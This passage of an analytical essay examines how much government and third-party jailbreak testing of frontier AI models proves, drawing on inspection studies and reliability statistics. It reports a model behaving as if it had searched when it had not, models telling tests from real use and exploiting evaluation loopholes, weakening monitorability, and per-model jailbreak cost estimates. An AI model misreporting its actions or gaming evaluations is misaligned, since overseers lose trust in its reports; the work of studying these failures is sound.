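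AISI compared two models six months apart and found that testers took 40 times longer to break into the later one. It did not claim that the two models were typical. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) incorrectly reported the gap as two years.

A single pair is also a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Suppose each minute of trying has the same chance of finding a jailbreak. If the two models were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one pair out of 43, so the second model was probably harder to break. But a true ratio of 5 or 200 would also fit these two results reasonably well, and AISI chose which pair to show.

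AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both models, and companies differ a great deal at any one time. Davies of AISI said in his December 2025 talk that his team took about 30 minutes to break the latest models from some providers and about five hours to break those from others, a tenfold gap. If the two models in AISI's comparison came from different companies, differences between the companies could account for a good part of the 40-fold gap.

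However, the figure may understate how much the defences improved. Davies's team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so it probably used better methods on the second model than on the first. Davies called the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

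Progress was much slower outside biology and in open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

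### Why the trend doesn't identify a cause

Like Davies in his talk, AISI attributes the gains mainly to the effort and money companies put into their defences. It could rule out the rival explanation that models become harder to trick simply because they become more capable. In a public competition it ran with the security firm Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

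AISI's work may still be part of the cause, because its testers were among the people finding universal jailbreaks for the companies to fix. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announced that safeguards were improving and mentioned the institute's work to strengthen them in the same sentence, which readers could easily take as cause and effect. But the companies had other reasons to improve. They had made public promises about dangerous models and had customers and reputations to protect, and their own researchers were inventing better defences.

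Another difficulty is that developers volunteer for testing. David Levine, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained to Congress why results from volunteers mislead. His example in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) was a voluntary programme run by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Its members had injury rates far below their industries' averages, but a firm needed a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Levine imagined 100 firms with average injury rates that all adopt the programme's methods, which he supposed have no effect. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by chance and others have more, and only those with fewer can join. The members' records then show that injuries fell after they adopted the methods, even though the methods did not cause the fall.

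No rule excludes developers with weak safeguards from AISI's tests, but a company that expects embarrassing results can decline to take part. That could help explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best in FAR.AI's tests. Google fits the pattern less well. UK AISI announced an expanded partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards were still easy to break the following July. It isn't public whether AISI had attacked that model's safeguards, so the case shows only that a partnership with a government tester doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

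Comparing the same company before and after it receives a finding removes some of these differences, but not all. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade users of harmful ideas, such as extremist ones, when asked. It reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that later models from all three did this far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The disclosure may well have helped, but the later models differed from the old ones in many ways, and FAR.AI's account includes no developer that it didn't tell, for comparison.

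Some of the trends AISI tracks are also getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-deployment tests to track the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Stronger safeguards during a period of testing don't show that the testing strengthened them, just as this decline doesn't show that AISI's testing made the models harder to monitor.

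In October 2025 a written parliamentary question asked the British government to assess how mandatory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. The minister, Narayan (2025), answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI tests models in voluntary collaboration with developers, that it had tested more than 30, and that AI capabilities were rising. He did not assess mandatory testing. AISI's data could hardly have supported a well-founded assessment, because they contain no comparison between developers that had to be tested and developers that didn't.

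### Random workplace inspections

Factory inspections often follow a bad accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever the inspector does, so the inspection looks more effective than it was. Choosing workplaces at random avoids this problem. Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace regulator, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in the *Science* article on which Levine based his testimony, compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had not been chosen.

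Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, compared with the other firms. The reduction appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections cost jobs or sales. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries instead of the logs firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order firms to fill them, so an inspection can make injuries appear to rise. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Counts of AI jailbreaks have the same weakness. A developer that lets in more testers will hear about more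 flaws, and its product may look worse than a rival product that nobody has examined.

Levine presented the study to Congress as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. Some of those firms may have been on the list but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar paths before the inspections, and the department was confident that the inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

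The same three economists later studied a federal programme that did keep its lottery records. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, gives results for 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. In workplaces selected for inspection by the lottery, injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 3% over that year and the next three. Only about 80% of these workplaces were inspected, so the effect of an inspection was nearer 4%, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would still occur about 7% of the time, and Arnold Ventures calls the evidence suggestive but not yet strong.

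The federal effect is much smaller than the Californian one, but the federal study was better designed, so its estimate deserves more weight. That estimate may be a little too low, because about a quarter of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery had an inspection within the next three years anyway, which narrows the difference between the groups. Even a small effect can be worth the money. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, the agency spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

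Levine mentions that an inspection could help by making a firm correct a violation, teaching it something, or getting it to pay more attention to safety afterwards. AISI can teach developers and draw their attention to safety, but it can't find them in violation of anything. Neither study separates these effects, so neither shows how much of the benefit would remain if the inspectors had no legal powers. According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, Toffel concluded that random, mandatory inspections were a better investment than voluntary programmes. That may be right, but the study did not test any voluntary programmes.

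Both studies also miss deterrence. If a firm fixes its machines because an inspector might come, but none does, it counts as uninspected, and its improvement makes inspections look less useful. A comparison of tested and untested AI models would have the same problem.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the main problem was that auditors weren't independent of the plants they audited. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

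In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

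The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use a private auditor, randomly assigned half to the new system, and gave each of those plants a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

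False reports of compliance fell by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a plant from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

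The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that independent checking can reduce a real harm, because the researchers traced the effect from the auditor's contract to the pollution. They introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they found some evidence outside the experiment that paying for accuracy helped. Honest audits alone probably would not have cleaned up the plants, since the regulator could also fine or close a plant and often used its powers when it had evidence.

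AISI and CAISI already meet one of the conditions in the Gujarat experiment, because governments pay them. Private testing firms that a developer selects and pays are closer to the old Gujarat system, though nothing suggests that they falsify results on anything like that scale. Government testers are weaker on another condition, because plants in the experiment had to accept their auditors, while a developer that dislikes AISI's findings can refuse to give it access to the next model. The experiment's repeat measurements would be fairly easy to copy. A second team could redo a random fifth of a model's tests, whoever ran them first, without telling the original testers which ones it would check.

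### Restaurant grades and a disputed success

Publicity might pressure developers even if a tester has no legal powers. For years the most popular evidence for this idea came from restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards that showed customers each restaurant's hygiene inspection results. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after that, and later researchers found the finding cited in most of the policy debates they could identify.

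Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, came to doubt the Los Angeles result while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much from year to year that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and they wondered why the fall had been so clear in Los Angeles. They obtained the original data, extended them from 5 years to 26, and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report.

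The longer records showed that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, with a peak around 1994. It was ending just as the grades arrived. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which never introduced grades:

| | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | 20.0 | 16.1 | −20% |
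| Orange County (no grades) | 20.3 | 12.0 | −41% |

Compared with Orange County, Los Angeles appears to have gained nothing from the grades, and possibly to have done worse, despite its 20% fall. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, including the north, which the outbreak had largely spared. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California without Los Angeles, they found the same benefit from grades in counties that had changed nothing. When they corrected the method and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

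Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that the decline still held compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it was not significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties, which would make those counties a bad comparison. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. The outbreak is a more convincing explanation. Investigators traced it largely to a single egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination.

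The famous result is unreliable, but the grades may still have done some good. In the corrected analysis of the original five years, the estimated effect of mandatory grades was zero, with a margin of error wide enough to include a fall of about 18%. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues warned that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

AISI's trend data have the same weakness as the original study. If a better type of classifier spreads through the industry in the year a government starts testing, the tested models' safeguards will improve for a reason unrelated to the tests. Only a comparison with similar models that no government tested could reveal this, as the comparison with Orange County did for Los Angeles.

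Ho and colleagues did not challenge the other 2003 findings, that inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports similar results from a later experiment, in which the review site Yelp showed hygiene scores for restaurants in San Francisco. People's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to earn a second. Publicity can therefore change what buyers and sellers do, though this evidence doesn't show that fewer people fell ill.

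A public grade also has to measure something real. *Fudging the Nudge*, based on more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found flaws in how cities designed and ran their grading systems. In New York, inspectors' judgments differed so much that the grades were unreliable. If two competent teams would score the same AI model very differently, publishing one team's score could reward a developer for happening to get the more lenient team.

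### Naming companies in a facial-analysis audit

An early study of publicity in AI dates from 2018, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They named the suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and showed that the software misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 21% to 35% of the time, and that of lighter-skinned men far less often.

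Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, to about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Megvii and 17% for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

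Publicity probably sped up the repairs, but this comparison does not prove it. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so we cannot tell whether they had been improving more slowly or had started from a worse position. With only five companies, the three named ones would have the three lowest error rates by chance one time in ten, even if publicity had no effect. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved its score by concentrating on faces like those.

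AISI did not name the models in its trends report, so the report did not apply this kind of pressure. FAR.AI names models in its leaderboard and plans to update it as new ones appear, so the leaderboard may be a better test of publicity's effect than AISI's report.

### Where the comparison with frontier testing fails

The studies in other fields differ in quality, and in the kind of pressure that stood behind the inspector.

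| Case | Compared with | Measured effect | Pressure on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | 409 matched firms | 9.4% fewer injuries | Inspectors enforcing the law |
| Federal workplaces | Workplaces not chosen in a lottery | 3% fewer serious injuries, not quite significant | Inspectors enforcing the law |
| Gujarat plants | Plants randomly left in the old system | 80% fewer false reports; less pollution | Fines or closure by the regulator |
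| Los Angeles restaurants | Other counties | 20% fewer hospital admissions at first; none in the corrected analysis | Customers who see the grade |
| Facial-analysis software | Two companies not named earlier | Much larger errors at the companies not named | Bad publicity |
| AISI's tests of safeguards | Nothing | About 40 times longer to break one model than another | The developer's own judgement |

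The clearest fall in harm came in Gujarat, when firms had to accept the examiner and a regulator could punish a bad result. Frontier AI testing has seldom worked like that. The nearest thing to a penalty was the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that the US government lifted the restriction once the company had dealt with a jailbreak. One episode with no comparison can't show how much such pressure improves safeguards.

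Voluntary testing may still have more than a tiny effect. A workplace inspector visits a firm perhaps once in several years, whereas AISI's experts worked with OpenAI's engineers about once a week for months. OpenAI wanted skilled attackers with nothing to sell, and AISI provided them. A factory owner may already know that a machine lacks a guard and be putting off the expense, in which case only the threat of a fine will help. But a developer may not know about a jailbreak, and learning of it could be enough to prompt a fix.

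Other differences make AI testing less promising. Unlike factory hazards, people who attack AI models adapt to get around fixes. The benefit of an inspection in California seemed to last for years, but developers replace their leading models within months, and fixes to the old model may not suit the new one.

Publicity also affects restaurants and AI developers differently. A poor hygiene grade sends customers to another restaurant, which punishes the owner and protects the customers. A poor safeguard score might not lose a developer many customers, since most have no wish to build a weapon, and the few who do can use the score to choose a model. Publicity could still work through buyers who care about safeguards for other reasons. FAR.AI proposes that governments refuse to buy models that fall below a minimum standard, so developers would lose sales over a bad score.

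Finally, the economists measured injuries and pollution, the harms that people wanted to reduce. AISI measured how long an expert took to get forbidden answers, and it cautions that this time may not indicate risk, because the answers might be wrong or useless to a novice.

### A comparison that could work for AI

An experiment that randomly assigned whole companies to government testing would be too small to give strong evidence. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose three for testing. Even the clearest result, in which the three tested developers improved the most, would happen by luck one time in 20. A government would also have to leave half of the most powerful models untested, which few people would accept.

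Researchers could instead hold a lottery between safeguard areas within each company. Suppose each of the six developers has safeguards in four areas, such as fraud, phishing, malware and advice on explosives. For each developer, a lottery picks two areas where AISI works closely with the engineers for six months. At the end of the six months, a separate team that doesn't know the result of the lottery measures how long it takes to break the safeguards in every area. The other two areas then get the same help. This design has 46,656 possible draws, so even a moderate effect would be much easier to distinguish from luck. Government testers can't work on every area at once anyway, and the most dangerous areas, such as biological weapons, could stay outside the lottery and always get attention first.

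This design has problems similar to those in the restaurant dispute. A repair in one area may strengthen the others, so the experiment would understate the benefit of testing. A developer might also move engineers away from the areas that AISI isn't examining, which would make the experiment overstate the benefit. Researchers could check for both problems by measuring all four areas before and after the lottery.

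A cheaper study could use the agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026. FAR.AI's figures for Gemini and Grok from July, only two months later, give a rough baseline. If the cost of breaking those models rises much faster than for similar models whose developers have no such agreement, that would be some evidence that government testing helps. The evidence would be weaker than a lottery could give, because FAR.AI named the companies' models when it published its figures, and embarrassment alone might have led the companies to fix the models.

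## How much a clean test result can prove

A test that finds no flaw is much weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of AISI's simulated challenges. These results don't prove that further attempts would also fail, whereas AISI's experts needed only one success to prove that GPT-5.5's safeguards could be broken.

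Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. At tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying every possible pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

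Dijkstra concluded that nobody can prove such a device correct while treating it as a black box, and that programmers should write programs whose internal structure they can reason about. This is hard to do with a language model, because its internal workings come from training and researchers only partly understand them.

Testing can sometimes show that a program has no bugs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input if a program accepts only a few, or can prove that it works over a limited range. But a language model accepts so many possible inputs that a thorough search for inputs that cause catastrophic failures may be impractical, as the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns. Testers usually have to settle for a claim about how often the model fails.

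### The bound when nothing fails

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the relevant requests, and a tester draws n of those requests at random. The model passes each one with probability 1 − p, so if the trials are independent, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli start from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

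If p were large, a clean result would be remarkable luck. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

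| Trials, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million relevant requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 30 |
| 3 million | One in a million | About 1 |

The limit is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the test, and the true rate may be far lower. A model that passes 1,000 trials may never fail, or it may fail nearly 3,000 times a day, and the tester cannot tell which from the count alone.

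For some harms, a million relevant requests a day is a plausible assumption. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a million would be fewer than one in 2,500. Far fewer people ask about nerve agents, but a single failure there could do more harm than thousands of rude replies. Testers therefore have to decide what failure rate is acceptable before deciding how many trials to run.

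Long tasks are the hardest to test this way. A simulated attack on a company network may take a model hours, and AISI has typically reported ten attempts per model. If all ten fail, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

### What engineers learned from older software

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight-control system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers would expect to run a single copy for 1.14 million years before seeing one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

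Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli analysed, failures fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. But the remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

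*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

They also derived a simple rule for a system that has not failed yet. If an observer knows only that a program has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another million clean hours is about one in a thousand. An observer who believes the program is much more reliable than that must be relying on something other than the 1,000 hours of testing.

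According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding systems, even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

AI testers can run trials faster than aircraft engineers can. A short conversation takes seconds, and a developer can run thousands at once, so three million trials would be expensive but possible. But a person or a program also has to judge all three million answers, and any failure the judge misses enters the formula as a pass.

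### Where the bound breaks down

The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh, random draw from the requests the model will face in use. AI tests seldom meet this condition.

Test items often resemble one another. If a tester writes 50 harmful requests and rewords each 20 times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the 1,000 trials carry only as much information as 50. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. Opus 5.5's clean record has a milder form of this weakness. If its 300 runs were independent, they would put its rate of attacks below 1%. But the runs covered only 100 challenges, so if repeated runs of a challenge always ended the same way, the limit would be 3%. Every challenge also concerned cybersecurity, so the result is not direct evidence about fraud or biology.

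Attackers search for weak points rather than drawing requests at random. Suppose a safeguard fails on one request in ten million. There is about a 74% chance that three million random trials would all pass, and the tester would then report a failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who learns from each refusal may find the weak point in far fewer tries, and the safeguard may then fail nearly every time the attacker exploits it. If the attacker publishes the method, the safeguard may fail just as often for anyone who reads it.

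The time and effort that skilled people spend trying to break a safeguard without success is a better measure of its strength than a failure rate. But a search that finds nothing is still limited evidence. In one of Anthropic's bounty exercises, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on a new safeguard without finding a universal jailbreak. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, another 1,736 hours of similar work would have an even chance of finding one. The true odds could be higher or lower, since both attackers and defences improve.

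A system may also be used in conditions that differ from those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

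OpenAI's own figures include a case where a clean test missed a real change. One of its standard tests uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored 0.0% on extremist content, the best possible result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of extremist answers in actual use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between the two models. The lower rate rests on very few cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But GPT-5.4 also scored 0.0%, and its rate in use was 4.6 per 100,000. A test would need tens of thousands of representative prompts to have a good chance of catching failures that rare.

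### How common the danger was to begin with

The bound leaves out anything the tester knew beforehand. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge as a prior probability that the model is dangerous, then updates that probability using the test result.

If 10% of 1,000 new models had a dangerous ability, a test that detects the ability in 70% of those models and never raises a false alarm would catch 70 and miss 30. All 900 harmless models would also pass, so a model with a clean result would have a 30/930, or about 3.2%, chance of being dangerous.

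The clean result is useful because it cuts the estimated risk by about two-thirds, but a positive result would have raised it from 10% to 100%. These numbers illustrate Dijkstra's asymmetry, which follows here from the assumption that the test can produce false negatives but not false positives.

The remaining risk depends heavily on both starting figures:

| Dangerous models the test catches | Risk after a clean result, if 10% of models are dangerous | Risk after a clean result, if 50% are |
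|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 41% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

As models become more capable, a larger share of them will probably have dangerous abilities, so a clean result on the same test will be less reassuring. A government that relied on last year's test would need to improve it just to keep the risk that remains after a clean result from rising.

Nobody knows how often tests catch the abilities they look for. Researchers can estimate this rate by training a model to hide an ability and asking testers to find it, although a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

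A second test helps if it fails for different reasons. If it also catches 70% and its misses are unrelated to the first test's, the remaining risk in the original example falls from 3.2% to about 1%. If it uses the same methods and misses the same models, the risk stays at 3.2%. Experience with software suggests a result in between. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. AISI and CAISI might likewise both miss an ability that is hard to bring out.

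### Weak attempts to draw out an ability

Testers can miss an ability because they don't try hard enough or in the right way. This problem, called under-elicitation, lowers the catch rate in the Bayesian example. A report on a rushed test may also look identical to one on a thorough test.

Repeating a test many times makes a clean result much stronger evidence. If a model can complete a certain cyberattack in 5% of its attempts, a tester who gives it ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that it can't do the task. With 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls below 1%. Even a low success rate matters, because a criminal who can check whether an attack worked needs only one success.

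In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful questions to five small models, without trying to trick them, to measure how much repetition can reveal. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. The automated judge that graded the answers presumably raised some false alarms. But it flagged only 18% of the questions for another model, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the difference.

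This experiment measured how reliably models refuse, not what they can do, and a single harmful answer in 10,000 is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. Still, the experiment shows how far a test that asks each question once can understate what a persistent user might get.

More effort can also mean better tools, better instructions or more computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. A tester with a small budget may therefore find less ability than a well-funded user could get from the same model a few months later.

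### When the model changes after the test

A clean result applies only to the version the testers examined, because any change made after the tests could introduce a new failure.

Repairs also change the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable it can make a program. They see only one way to become confident in a fix, which is to run the repaired program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. So after a developer blocks a jailbreak, the tester would have to repeat both that attack and a good part of the earlier testing, because the system has changed somewhat since the clean trials.

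Changes too small to count as a new model may also matter. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, and a single test before release would miss that variation. During those months, OpenAI updated the standing instructions it gives its models and made other adjustments, and users' requests changed too, so the researchers can't say how much each contributed.

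A developer's record of safe models gives only limited assurance that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models, the next has a six in seven chance of being safe and a one in seven chance of being unsafe. This calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't.

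### Estimating failures too rare to see

A clean test can still show that failures are rare. If a model failed on 1% of requests, it would pass all 1,000 random trials in only about one of every 23,000 such tests. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can responsibly claim that this version fails on less than 0.3% of similar requests. For many everyday harms, such as a shopping assistant insulting customers, that may be all the assurance a buyer needs.

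For rarer failures, researchers have been developing methods that get more information from each trial. The simplest is to record how close the model came to failing. A language model's answers vary, so even a request it nearly always refuses has a small probability of drawing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each of 900 requests, then extended the trend in the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests. In tests of misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

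A forecast like this works only if the small set contains the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give an example in which one request in a hundred million defeats a model's refusals. A test of a million requests would probably include no such request, while ten billion requests in real use would include about a hundred. When they applied the forecasting method to real users' toxic messages, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. They propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast, which worked well in small experiments.

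Other methods concentrate testing where failures are likely, then correct the estimate for that bias. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 focuses on half-finished answers that seem likely to end in failure. Ordinary sampling may need about a million answers to measure a failure that occurs once in 100,000. The new method, tested on a very small story-writing model, used about 14,000 answers per run, and the average of 40 runs was within about 4% of the right rate. But the results of single runs varied by more than the rate itself, so a tester who could do only one run might be badly misled.

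#### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI has the best evidence from real use. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An AI grader counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the model's use of tools, and these counts serve as a forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

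Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect) on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's older test of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the older test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

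The correlation makes the method look better than it is. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so copying the previous model's rates would also produce respectable forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat copying in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. It was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating copying in 8 of 11 categories. These larger changes matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model.

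The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. An underestimate of 21 times would be unacceptable for a dangerous failure, so the simulation needs to match the product more closely before anyone relies on it to predict such failures.

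The same team also used a more cautious version of the zero-failure bound. After GPT-5.4's release, they examined about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The simple formula would put the rate of any new kind below 0.0004%. They claimed only that it was below about 0.003%, because they assumed their audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Government testers could do the same. The simple formula assumes that the examiner misses nothing, while this version states how much the examiner might miss, and a critic can check that assumption.

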